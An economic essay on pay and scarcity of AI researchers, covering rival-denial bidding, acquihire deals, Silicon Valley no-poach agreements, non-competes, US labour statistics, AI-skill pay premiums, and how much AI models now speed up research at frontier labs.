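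A lab can bid more for a researcher than the researcher produces when some of its gain would come at a rival's expense. Suppose there are only two labs, and whichever employs a certain researcher earns $30 million more a year, $20 million of it from customers who switch from the other lab.

1. If Lab A hires her, its profit before her pay rises by $30 million.
2. If Lab B hires her instead, Lab A loses $20 million.
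3. The difference to Lab A is $50 million, so it would pay up to that much. The same is true of Lab B.

Bidding can therefore raise her pay to $50 million, although she adds only $30 million to her employer's profit and $10 million to the two labs' combined profit. The winner ends up $20 million worse off than if she had never existed, but no worse off than if it had lost the bidding. Huxiu (虎嗅网) argues that the highest offers in AI work this way, because employers base their bids on what they would lose if a rival hired the person.

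This effect weakens as more labs compete. With four labs, the three that miss out might share the $20 million loss, and each lab would then bid at most about $37 million. The effect disappears if rivals can easily find someone just as good. So it can raise pay further when researchers are scarce, but it can't explain high pay without scarcity.

Companies rarely admit to hiring people to weaken a rival. But an employee of a large Chinese company described such an effort to 36Kr, in a report carried by 华尔街见闻. The employee said the company had listed a rival's ten most important people and was trying to recruit them all. If they refused, it would encourage them to start their own companies and help them find investors. Since the company gains no skills when someone leaves to found a start-up, its purpose must have been at least partly to harm the rival. This is one anonymous person's account,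 so it shows that the practice exists but not that it is common.

In some important fields, ByteDance keeps two teams of similar ability so that one can take over if a competitor hires the other. This is expensive, but the company had lost nearly 70 key technical staff from its AI models division in a year. If other companies do the same, they will want more researchers than their projects need, which raises pay even if the research becomes no more valuable.

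Depriving a rival of its staff may not work for long, though. Meta hired 778 research scientists in the year to August 2026 and lost 785, according to the same LinkedIn-based figures from People in AI. Many of those who left were probably not recent recruits, but a company losing people at that rate can't expect to keep every researcher away from its competitors.

### Start-ups bought for their staff

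Large technology companies have also paid start-ups for their leading staff, usually by hiring the staff directly and paying the start-up to license its technology. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), three US senators, described six such deals in a letter to the competition authorities. The table adds the sums for Adept (虎嗅网) and Character.AI (Siegler, 2026, *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*).

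| Buyer and start-up | Date | Reported sum | Whom the buyer hired | What happened to the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Most of the staff | Ordinary employees' options became almost worthless |
| Amazon, Adept | June 2024 | $330 million | The co-founders | Regulators opened an informal inquiry |
| Google, Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | The co-founders | Filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 |
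| Meta, Scale AI | June 2025 | Over $14 billion, for 49% of the company | The chief executive and other leading staff | Lost Google and other customers; cut 200 jobs |
| Google, Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Two co-founders and the research team | Another company, Cognition, bought the rest |
| Nvidia, Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | The founder, the president and others | The Justice Department is investigating the deal |

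Much of this money goes to the start-up's investors rather than its researchers, and some pays for technology or shares. Groq designs chips, for example, so its technology was probably a large part of what Nvidia wanted. These sums therefore give only a very loose upper limit on what a researcher is worth.

Google's deal with Character.AI is the clearest case of a buyer wanting people more than a business. McKim (2026), in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*, notes that Character.AI had millions of users, but Google hired the founders and licensed the technology instead of buying the company. In October 2026 Character.AI agreed to sell some of its remaining assets to Disney for $20 million, less than 1 per cent of what Google had paid. The founders' departure may explain only part of that difference, because the sale came two years later and Disney had already hired Character.AI's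 new chief executive, who brought many of his technical staff with him.

Google didn't keep its most famous recruit for long either. *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, one of the founders, left for OpenAI in June 2026. If a large part of the $2.7 billion was for him, Google got less than two years of work for it. It may still have been worth the money, since he helped lead the Gemini models during that time.

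Rao thinks a lack of top researchers was the main reason for deals like Inflection's. Officials at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are considering another possibility, that large companies use these deals to buy up future competitors, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). They also want to know whether companies structure the deals to avoid merger review. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* describes a similar inquiry. A company could make the same deal both to hire scarce researchers and to buy up a future competitor, and nobody outside the companies can separate the two motives.

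Founders also have a simpler reason to accept. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) points out that even well-funded start-ups struggle to get the computing power and data that Google, Microsoft and Meta already have. A founder can therefore be worth much more inside a large company than in their own start-up.

### When employers agreed not to recruit from each other

If competition between employers raises pay, pay should be lower when employers agree not to compete. Several Silicon Valley companies made such agreements in the 2000s. The Justice Department found that senior executives at Apple and Google had agreed, no later than 2006, not to approach each other's employees. After a Google recruiter contacted an Apple employee, Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, told Steve Jobs that the recruiter would be fired within the hour. Apple had similar agreements with Adobe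 and Pixar, and Google had them with Intel and Intuit. The companies kept lists of employers that recruiters must not call, and the agreements covered every kind of job.

The Justice Department began investigating no-poaching agreements in 2009 and reached a settlement with six companies in September 2010 that banned them. Google said at the time that there was no evidence its policy had affected wages, according to eWeek's *Google, Apple, Others Lift No Poaching Ban*.

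The economist Matthew Gibson later found that it had. Gibson (2024), in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, estimates that the agreements reduced salaries by 5.6 per cent. He used salaries that employees had reported to the website Glassdoor between 2007 and 2018. As Gibson (2021), in *Policy Brief*, explains, the method has these steps:

1. He took eight companies with at least one agreement: the six above, eBay and Lucasfilm.
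2. He compared their salaries with those for similar jobs at other technology companies, mostly Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco.
3. He looked at how the difference changed after the investigation forced the agreements to end.

Salaries at the eight companies were about 5 per cent lower than at the others while the agreements lasted. The gap began to close after 2009 and had disappeared by 2012. The agreements are a likely cause of the gap, because they ended when they did as a result of the investigation rather than a change in the companies' business. The Upjohn Institute, which funded the research, estimates that workers lost about $28,000 each over five years, and at least $3.1 billion in total. The companies paid $435 million to settle the workers' claims.

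The true effect on pay may have been larger than Gibson's estimate. Posner and Zheng (2025) write in *The Silicon Valley No-Poach Conspiracy* that more than forty technology companies took part in no-poach agreements over three decades. If some of Gibson's comparison companies were among them, their salaries were held down too, and his estimate is too low. Share bonuses were also about 40 per cent lower at the eight companies during the agreements, though far fewer people reported them. That matters for AI researchers, who receive much of their pay in shares.

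The number of engineers didn't suddenly change in 2009, so this is good evidence that the rules of competition can change pay even when supply stays the same. Removing a 5.6 per cent reduction raises pay by about 6 per cent. In the earlier example of a country with 40,000 AI researchers, universities had to produce 20 per cent more entrants for ten years to change pay by about as much. *The Effect of Franchise No-poaching Restrictions on Worker Earnings* (Callaci, Gibson and colleagues, 2024) found that a campaign against similar agreements in fast-food and other franchises, where pay is much lower, also raised advertised pay by 6 per cent.

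Top pay for AI researchers began to climb steeply in the early 2010s, soon after the agreements ended. Renewed competition may have contributed, especially through share awards, but a 6 per cent effect on salaries is far too small to explain most of the rise.

### Non-compete clauses

An employer can also limit competition through its contracts with employees. A non-compete clause bars someone who leaves from working for a competitor for a period, often six months or a year. California has refused to enforce these clauses against employees since the nineteenth century, with few exceptions. A researcher at OpenAI in San Francisco can therefore resign on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday, although trade-secret law still forbids taking confidential files or using OpenAI's secret methods.

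Most other US states enforce non-competes within limits. The FTC tried to ban nearly all of them in 2024, but a court in Texas blocked the rule and the FTC dropped its appeal in 2025. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind has required some researchers in Britain to wait up to a year, with pay, before joining a competitor. Trading firms use similar clauses to protect their strategies, and Cahn has also contrasted them with AI labs in this respect.

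A non-compete that delays a researcher's move by a year makes them much less attractive to a rival that wants current methods, because the methods they know will be old by then. The delay matters less to a rival that wants general skill, so non-competes should reduce the premium for recent inside knowledge most.

The best direct evidence comes from Hawaii, which banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Locked In?*, found that job moves then rose by 11 per cent and new employees' pay by 4 per cent. The effect could be larger for people whose knowledge is worth millions to a rival than for these ordinary technology workers. However, reported AI pay rose sharply in China in 2026 even though the law there allows non-competes of up to two years for senior and technical staff, which is a reason not to expect too large an effect.

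Non-competes also have an advantage in Terviö's model. In the example above, a lab that could cap outside offers at $10 million a year would break even on testing newcomers, and with a lower cap it would profit. A ban on non-competes therefore raises the pay of proven people both by letting rivals bid for them now and by reducing the number of newcomers who get a chance to prove themselves. But when people can move freely, their know-how spreads to more companies, which can then train more people. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI researchers.

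### Applicants and supervisors in AI safety

AI safety research is a useful check because its training programmes are separate from university admissions. MATS, based in Berkeley, pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers for about three months. Anthropic runs a similar fellowship in which its own researchers supervise the fellows. Both programmes have far more applicants than places.

The number of supervisors limits how many people a training programme can take. If 50 supervisors can each take two people, the programme has 100 places whether 1,000 people apply or 5,000. More applicants might raise the standard of those who get in, but the programme would train the same number of people.

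At the senior end of the career ladder, METR says that a lack of talent limits its growth, even though it offers high pay. Long queues of beginners alongside empty senior posts suggest that experience is scarce, rather than that the field attracts too few people. The queues may make the supply of beginners look larger than it is, though, because people apply to several programmes and many of them may be unsuitable.

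A shortage of supervisors can ease without help from universities. If 50 supervisors train 100 people a year, and one trainee in ten becomes a supervisor after three years, there will eventually be ten new supervisors a year, a fifth of the original 50. Frontier labs can slow this growth by hiring supervisors away, but the loss is partly offset because some researchers at the labs also supervise MATS trainees.

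### Why the doctorate still matters

Universities still strongly influence who gains this experience, because a doctorate remains a common way into a lab. Companies especially want young academics with a strong record. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, cite a study of almost seven million papers, which estimated that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This compares two very different groups, so it exaggerates how selective companies are overall, but it suggests that they use academic success to decide who gets a chance.

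In Terviö's terms, a doctorate is a cheap first trial that somebody else pays for. Suppose it lets a lab pick newcomers of whom one in five turns out to be excellent, instead of one in ten. Ten trials then produce two leaders instead of one for the same $100 million. The lab can match outside offers of up to $20 million a year and still break even, up from $10 million. More trials become worthwhile, and the number of proven people grows.

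A country that closed its doctoral programmes would therefore soon find it harder to replace the people who lead training runs. But adding places to those programmes is a slow and indirect way to produce more of them, since new graduates would still need a company to give them a chance. Universities could do more about the bottleneck by giving students time on large computing clusters, where they can make some of their expensive mistakes before a lab has to pay for them. Universities could also publish the results, including the failures. According to Bratton, Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski is encouraging academics to do more open research for a related reason. If more training recipes were public, companies would have less reason to pay a premium for someone who learned one at a rival.

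## What the wider market for technical workers shows

If universities trained too few technical people in general, pay should be rising quickly and jobs should be easy to find throughout computing, not just at frontier labs. Recent US figures mostly show the opposite. Pay for research scientists in computing has stagnated, and young software developers are finding it harder to get work. Jobs that require AI skills are the main exception.

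### Research scientists in official statistics

The official job category closest to AI researchers is "computer and information research scientists". They design new uses for computing technology, and include specialists in robotics and programming languages as well as AI. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), a US government survey of employers, they held 37,200 jobs in May 2025 and earned $153,930 on average. Software developers held 1.69 million jobs and earned an average of $148,100, only about 4 per cent less.

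Median pay has also grown slowly. The table's May 2024 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, and its May 2025 figures come from *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, a newer page of the same career guide.

| Occupation | Median pay, May 2024 | Median pay, May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | $112,590 | $120,230 | +6.8% |
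| Computer hardware engineers | $155,020 | $161,740 | +4.3% |
| All computer occupations | $105,990 | $109,470 | +3.3% |
| All workers | $49,500 | $50,980 | +3.0% |
| Software developers and testers | $131,450 | $134,040 | +2.0% |
| Computer programmers | $98,670 | $100,390 | +1.7% |
| Computer and information research scientists | $140,910 | $140,300 | −0.4% |

A general shortage of research scientists should have pushed their pay up faster than other people's. But the survey could miss some of that rise, because it covers only salary, commissions and bonuses tied to output, not other bonuses or shares. A researcher with a salary of $400,000 and shares worth $1 million a year counts as earning $400,000. The estimates also combine six rounds of the survey over three years. Estimates for consecutive years share four rounds, so a sudden change in pay takes time to appear.

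The median also depends on who the employers are. In May 2024 the federal government employed 29 per cent of research scientists, at a median of $123,340. The median was $85,290 at state universities and $237,990 at software publishers, and nine in ten people in the occupation earned less than that higher figure. If jobs move from one kind of employer to another, the overall median can rise or fall even when no employer changes what it pays.

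Job titles are another problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic call many of their researchers "members of technical staff", whom an employer could easily report as software developers. The official category for computing researchers of every kind had only about 26,000 jobs in 2024 outside the federal government and state universities. Akcigit and colleagues counted about 22,500 AI researchers in industry alone around 2020, so many of them probably appear under other occupations. The official figures are fairly good evidence that ordinary research scientists aren't in short supply, but we can learn very little from them about frontier labs.

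### What job projections can and can't show

Research scientists are among the ten fastest-growing US occupations in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), with expected growth of 21.8 per cent between 2025 and 2035. These projections can't show whether there will be an overall shortage or surplus of workers, because the Bureau's method assumes that the economy will be at full employment in 2035 and links the number of jobs to the number of workers.

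The growth is also small in absolute terms, at 8,400 jobs over the decade according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *The 10 fastest-growing jobs in America over the next decade*, or about 840 a year. Employers must also replace people who retire or change occupation, and the previous edition of the projections included about 3,200 total openings a year. North American universities award roughly 2,200 computing doctorates a year and many more master's degrees, which are the usual entry requirement for the occupation. Not all of these graduates want research jobs, but the projection doesn't suggest that employers will run out of qualified people.

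An increase of 8,400 jobs, or 21.8 per cent, implies that there were about 38,500 jobs in 2025, down from 40,300 in 2024. Federal job cuts may explain some of the fall, because many research scientists work for the government.

The outlook for software developers has weakened a lot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected their employment to grow by 15.8 per cent from 2024 to 2034, but a year later it projected only 10 per cent for 2025 to 2035. Even the lower projection could be badly wrong, because the Bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress becomes much faster.

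### Salaries in visa filings

Visa filings include salaries at the frontier labs themselves. An American company hiring someone on an H-1B visa must tell the Department of Labor what salary it will pay, and the department publishes the figures. In 2025 Business Insider found filings for 29 technical staff at OpenAI, with an average salary of about $292,000, and 14 at Anthropic, with an average of $387,500. These averages are two to three times the official median for research scientists.

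Companies have good reason to report these salaries accurately, because they can be penalized for false statements. But the filings give base salary and leave out shares. Shares made up almost two-thirds of Anthropic's recorded staff costs in the third quarter of 2026. If they made up the same proportion of these employees' pay, someone with a salary of $387,500 would earn about $1.1 million in total.

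The number of filings is a poor measure of hiring. A company may file again for the same person when a visa needs renewing or the workplace changes, and it may file for someone who never starts. The filings also leave out Americans and permanent residents, and "technical staff" can include engineers who do no research. The filings are useful evidence that ordinary technical staff at the labs earn high salaries, but they cover too few people to show how pay is changing.

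### The extra pay for AI skills

Job advertisements cover far more employers. *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026) studied a random sample of ten million US advertisements from 2018 to 2025. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, between 1 and 1.5 per cent of advertisements listed an AI skill. By the end of 2025, nearly 3.5 per cent did. Over the same period, the pay premium for these jobs rose from about 15–20 per cent to almost 30 per cent.

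It looks as if demand has risen and supply hasn't fully caught up, which makes this rise the best evidence in the wider market for some kind of scarcity. But most of the jobs are not in AI research. Castaneda and colleagues counted a job as an AI role if the advertisement mentioned at least one of 279 skills, so the job could be in marketing or finance.

Several other things could make demand look stronger than it is:

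- The 3.5 per cent is a share, so it can rise because employers advertise fewer other jobs.
- The data company behind the sample removes duplicates, but an employer can advertise a post without filling it.
- Employers tend to add requirements when they have plenty of applicants, as Modestino and colleagues found in 2020. Some of the growth in AI requirements may therefore reflect a weak job market, not a lack of candidates.

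Only about 36 per cent of the advertisements gave a salary, though the proportion was almost the same for AI jobs and other jobs. These figures, too, exclude pay in company shares.

The size of the premium depends heavily on which jobs one compares. Castaneda and colleagues calculated the 30 per cent by comparing jobs in the same industry, state and period that required similar education and experience, but were not necessarily in the same occupation. They could therefore have compared a machine-learning engineer at a bank with a bank manager who had a similar degree. Part of the premium may be extra pay for technical work in general.

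The pay premium for AI skills is usually smaller when the jobs compared are more alike. In 2021 Alekseeva and colleagues found that US advertisements listing AI skills offered 11 per cent more than others from the same employer, and 5 per cent more than others with the same job title. Bone and colleagues found a premium of 23 per cent in British advertisements in 2025, more than the premium for a master's degree. Garcia-Lazaro and colleagues found about 9 per cent for AI and cybersecurity skills in Britain. These studies cover different years and countries, so the comparison method is unlikely to explain all the differences. Comparing only jobs with the same title can also understate the premium, because AI skills may help a worker get a better job title.

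None of these comparisons fully separates the skill from the kind of worker who has it. People who know machine learning are often good at mathematics, which employers would pay for anyway. Suppose such people would earn 20 per cent more than otherwise similar workers even if they had never studied AI. If the measured premium were 30 per cent, the AI skill would then raise pay by only about 8 per cent, because 1.30 divided by 1.20 is 1.08. A better test would follow the same people before and after they learn the skill, but job advertisements don't describe the people who fill the jobs.

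AI jobs were more likely than others to offer remote work and parental leave, even after Castaneda and colleagues controlled for salary and occupation. The premium therefore doesn't seem to compensate for unpleasant conditions.

The premium rose most among small and medium-sized firms. This could mean that ordinary companies began competing for AI skills, which would fit a wider shortage. It could also result from how the study measures a firm's size, which is by the number of advertisements the firm had in the sample in 2018. A company founded later had none that year, so Anthropic, which began in 2021, may count as a small firm. Castaneda and colleagues also point out that AI jobs may differ more from a firm's other jobs at small firms than at large ones.

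Even if scarcity caused the whole premium, it would explain very little of the pay at the top. Thirty per cent of a typical developer's salary is about $41,000, and some frontier researchers receive more than that every week.

### A stable premium over fifty years

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, used census data from 1970 to 2022 to compare average pay for computer scientists and systems analysts with average pay in the whole US economy. Computing workers always earned more, but Douglas and Verstyuk were surprised to find that the premium was "remarkably stable".

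The number of computing workers grew faster than the overall workforce, though much more slowly after 2000 than before. Employers therefore attracted many more of them over the decades without having to raise their relative pay. In the simple model of pay, demand for computing workers thus did not outgrow supply by more than it did for workers in general. This is strong evidence against a lasting shortage of technical graduates, at least up to 2022.

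It doesn't contradict a rising premium for AI skills, because the AI group is too small to change the average much. If 5 per cent of the people in an occupation get a 30 per cent rise, average pay rises by only 1.5 per cent. A few people earning millions in shares could also be nearly invisible in census data, which record the wages and salaries people report.

Douglas and Verstyuk looked at pay mainly as a step toward measuring the human effort behind AI progress. They used the stable premium to justify counting workers without adjusting for changes in skill. They judged its stability from a chart and did not test it formally. They acknowledge that the occupation they studied is much broader than AI, so their result is better evidence about computing degrees in general than about AI doctorates.

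### Fewer jobs for young developers

The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 in the United States has fallen by nearly 20 per cent from its 2024 level, according to Stanford HAI. The group covers only four years of age, so roughly a quarter of its members turn 26 each year. If employers hired no young developers for a year, the group would shrink by about a quarter even if they dismissed nobody. The fall therefore probably reflects a sharp drop in hiring, and is weak evidence about developers who already have several years' experience.

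New graduates have also had some difficulty. Unemployment among recent computer science graduates was 6.1 per cent in 2023, compared with 3.2 per cent for philosophy graduates, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. But only about one in six of the computer science graduates with jobs was in work that didn't need a degree, a low rate compared with other subjects, and their median pay was $80,000. Philosophy graduates may have lower unemployment because they are quicker to accept jobs outside their field. So computer science graduates are still paid well, but employers are not short of them.

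There are four main explanations for the fall in young developers' employment.

**AI tools.** Coding tools can now do many of the simple tasks that companies used to give beginners. Stanford HAI cites studies in which AI raised productivity in software development by 26 per cent. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from a large payroll company to test whether AI has reduced employment among young workers. They compared workers within the same firm, so that anything affecting the whole firm would cancel out. In the first version of the study, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

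AI explains the later part of this fall better than its beginning, though. Young developers' employment in those records peaked in late 2022, before AI tools were much good at programming. Even in 2025, in almost every business function, fewer than 10% of organisations used AI agents.

The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from almost zero in early 2022 to more than 5 per cent in 2023. Higher rates hurt technology start-ups in particular, because investors have to wait a long time for profits. A tax change in 2022 also made companies deduct software development costs over several years instead of all at once. Both changes fit the timing of the early decline, but they fit the contrast between age groups less well, unless companies saved money mainly by not hiring, which affects beginners most.

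Technology companies hired very quickly during the pandemic, then cut many jobs in 2022 and 2023. They may have needed few beginners until their workforces were back to a normal size. This explanation becomes weaker with each year, and it can't easily account for a further fall after 2024.

The number of US bachelor's degrees in computing more than doubled in the decade to 2022, to over 100,000 a year. This makes it harder for each graduate to find a job, but it shouldn't reduce the number of jobs. So when the number of young people in work falls, lower demand must be at least part of the reason.

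The evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributed. But three of them reduce demand and the fourth increases supply, so all four weaken the argument that employers want more graduates than universities produce.

Students seem to have noticed the weaker job market, as computer science enrolment at four-year US universities fell by 11 per cent between 2024 and 2025. The fall in new students could be much larger, because total enrolment includes every year of the course. If the four year groups had been equal in size and only the newest had shrunk, it would have had to shrink by 44 per cent. Some existing students probably changed subject too, so the true fall in new students is likely to be below 44 per cent.

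If the decline continues, fewer developers will graduate around the end of the decade, and employers could then complain of a shortage again, as in Freeman's cobweb model. The decline can't have contributed to the extreme pay offers of 2025, because most of the missing students would not have graduated by then.

### How a shortage can exist inside a surplus

A country can have too many new lawyers and too few patent lawyers. Computing can likewise have a surplus of workers in the wider field and a shortage in one speciality, if people can't move into that speciality quickly. A single firm may even add to both the surplus and the shortage. Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2022 that firms whose work was suited to AI advertised more AI jobs and fewer other jobs.

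There are so many software developers in the US that even a small movement into AI research would affect researchers' pay. Two per cent of them is about 34,000 people, almost as many as there are in the official occupation of research scientists. If a tenth of those 34,000 could become research scientists, the occupation would grow by 9 per cent. With the elasticities used earlier, 1 for demand and 0.5 for supply, its pay would be about 6 per cent lower.

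The time it takes to move into a speciality matters when demand for it is growing quickly. Suppose demand grows by 30 per cent a year. If retraining takes three months, the people arriving now decided to move when demand was 6 per cent lower than it is today. If it takes two years, they decided when demand was 41 per cent lower, and if it takes a seven-year doctorate, 84 per cent lower. A shortage can therefore last for years even if everyone responds to high pay immediately.

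People seem to move quickly into jobs that use AI. The share of advertisements listing AI skills more than doubled in three years, while the pay premium for them rose by only about ten percentage points. If employers filled these jobs about as often as others, many people must have learned the skills in that time. A developer may be able to meet some of the requirements after a short course.

Moving into research usually takes longer. A master's degree, the typical requirement for research scientists, takes two to three years. The three-month programmes in AI safety have few places. Nobody can learn to lead a large training run on a course.

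This is the most convincing reply to the argument that AI researchers can't be scarce because some programmers are unemployed. If the obstacle is moving from general computing into research, short research courses and paid trial posts for people who already have a degree would probably help sooner than training more computing graduates.

### How an official body tests for a shortage

Some governments give easier visas to occupations that are short of workers. In Britain, an independent group of experts called the Migration Advisory Committee judges which occupations those are. Its *Temporary Shortage List* (2026) assessed 82 occupations below degree level on four indicators, comparing each occupation's trend since 2019 with the UK average. The last column applies the same indicators to computing in the United States.

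| Indicator | Why it could show a shortage | US computing |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly pay | Employers raise pay to attract and keep staff | Below-average growth for developers and research scientists; rising premium for AI skills |
| Weekly hours | Employers get existing staff to work longer | Unclear, because official yearly salaries assume a standard 2,080 hours |
| Advertisements per 100 employees | Employers recruit more actively | Weak for technology jobs in general; probably rising for AI skills |
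| Time that advertisements stay open | Employers struggle to find applicants | Unclear for AI researchers, because the labs don't publish it |

By the committee's test, pay growth shows no sign of a shortage in most of the field. Median pay for all US workers rose by 28 per cent between May 2019 and May 2025, from $39,810. Pay rose more slowly both for software developers and testers (25 per cent, from $107,510) and for research scientists (14 per cent, from $122,840).

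Slow pay growth doesn't rule out a shortage, however. Low-paid Americans had unusually large rises after the pandemic, which made it harder for pay in any well-paid occupation to grow faster than average. Conversely, the Migration Advisory Committee warns that above-average growth may only mean that an occupation is catching up from a low starting point.

Job advertisements point the same way. The job site Indeed reported in July 2025 that US technology postings were 36 per cent below their level in early 2020. The number of people working as developers had not fallen nearly as much, so advertisements per employee must have dropped too. Advertisements for AI skills are rising, but nobody has a good count of employees with those skills from which to calculate the same ratio.

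The committee treats no single indicator as decisive. Its figures rarely showed a clear shortage, so it relied mainly on written evidence from government departments, supplemented by evidence from employers and trade unions. It found this evidence generally weak and gave borderline occupations the benefit of the doubt. Only seven of them failed at this stage.

For an occupation that passed to get on the list, the committee also wanted a credible plan to recruit or train more people in Britain, protection against exploitation, and a good reason to think visas would help. It recommended 28 occupations for 18 months and none for the full three years. A government that applied the same approach to AI researchers would ask the labs what they were doing to train newcomers, as well as how hard they found it to hire.

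The Migration Advisory Committee's *Assessing labour market shortages* (2017) replaced old job-centre figures with data from online advertisements and revised the thresholds for a shortage. Mondaq's *Home Secretary commissions MAC review of IT and engineering sectors* notes that IT jobs were on Britain's official shortage list for years, but not on the list that replaced it in April 2024. The new list mainly helped employers who paid below the normal salary threshold, and IT jobs usually pay more, so their absence doesn't prove that a shortage had ended.

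The committee later found, in *Professionals in IT and engineering*, that employers relied more on visas to fill IT professional jobs than other graduate jobs. This could mean either that local workers are scarce or that employers have become used to recruiting abroad.

AI researchers as a group would easily pass the pay test, because their pay in US industry rose much faster in the 2010s than other scientists' pay did. But a sudden rise in demand would have the same effect, which is why the committee also looks at whether employers struggle to fill their posts. The best public evidence on this for frontier labs is how quickly they grow. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold in 21 months. Many of the new staff were not researchers, and the company may have failed to get some of the people it wanted most, but an employer with a severe general staff shortage could hardly have grown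 so fast.

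## Whether AI systems can fill the gap

Frontier labs can now use AI models as research labour. Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that its models write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research" (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Copies of a new model can start work on the day it is ready, whereas a doctoral student who starts in autumn 2026 will finish in 2031 if the degree takes five years, or in 2033 if it takes the median seven. So the value of training more researchers depends on what AI can do by then, and on whether it replaces researchers or makes them more useful.

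### How automation can raise or lower pay

Suppose a research project takes 100 days of a researcher's time. Writing code and running experiments takes 60 days, and choosing the question, designing the tests and interpreting the results takes 40. If AI takes over the first 60 days at almost no cost, three things happen:

1. Each project needs 60 per cent less human time, so the same number of projects requires fewer researchers.
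2. A researcher who used to finish 2.5 projects in a working year of 250 days can now finish 6.25, so each day spent on the remaining tasks produces more.
3. Projects become cheaper, so more of them are worth running.

Pay rises only if the third effect is large enough. Suppose the labs together employ 1,000 researchers and run 2,500 projects a year, and the elasticity of supply is 0.5 as before. The two columns differ only in how many more projects the labs want when projects become cheaper:

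| | Pay rises | Pay falls |
|---|---|---|
| Extra projects wanted when the cost falls by 1% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Projects wanted at the old pay | 9,900 | 4,000 |
| Researchers needed at the old pay | 1,580 | 630 |
| Change in pay | +26% | −37% |
| Researchers employed at the new pay | 1,120 | 800 |

In the first column, cutting the cost of a project by 60 per cent makes about four times as many projects worth running. At 40 days each, they need 1,580 researchers, which is 0.46 log points more than the labs have. Dividing by the sum of the two elasticities (1.5 + 0.5) gives a rise in pay of 0.23 log points, or 26 per cent. Pay rises if the demand elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1, because at 1 the extra projects use up exactly the time that AI saves.

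The example leaves out the compute that experiments need. Including it makes a fall in pay more likely. If staff account for 30 per cent of a project's cost and compute for the rest, saving 60 per cent of the staff time makes the project only 18 per cent cheaper. The labs would still have to run 2.5 times as many projects to need the same number of researchers.

The example also assumes that every researcher can do every task. Suppose instead that 400 of the 1,000 researchers do all the choosing and interpreting, the other 600 only write code and run experiments, and AI takes over all the work of the 600. Every extra project needs 40 days of work from the 400, so their pay rises by about 99 per cent in the first column and 58 per cent in the second. Average demand for researchers can therefore fall while pay for those with the best judgement rises sharply.

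This lasts only while some tasks need a person. If AI learns to do the last 40 days of work as well as a person, no lab will pay a researcher more than it costs to run the AI. Pay could climb for years and then drop suddenly, so high pay in 2026 is a poor guide to what someone will earn after graduating in the early 2030s.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at AI's effect on a lab's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed some 15 employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

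METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

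METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. The compute a lab uses for experiments is separate from training compute, and a lab has good reason to buy more of it when its researchers suddenly have more ideas to test. In Tadepalli's model, doubling research labour alone makes progress 46 per cent faster, while doubling both labour and experimental compute makes it twice as fast.

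The same model gives a rough estimate of how much research labour AI has added. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's figures that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Achieving that speed-up without extra compute would take about 2.6 times as much research labour. If AI caused only 45 per cent of a doubling in the pace of progress, matching its contribution would take about 1.8 times as much labour. By comparison, training 20 per cent more researchers at universities in the earlier example enlarged the workforce by only 8 per cent after ten years.

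The comparison overstates how well AI can fill the gap, because the work AI does may not be the work a lab is short of. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". The evidence is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

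### Strong engineers with weak judgement

A second November study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), measured models' time horizons for METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It is doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

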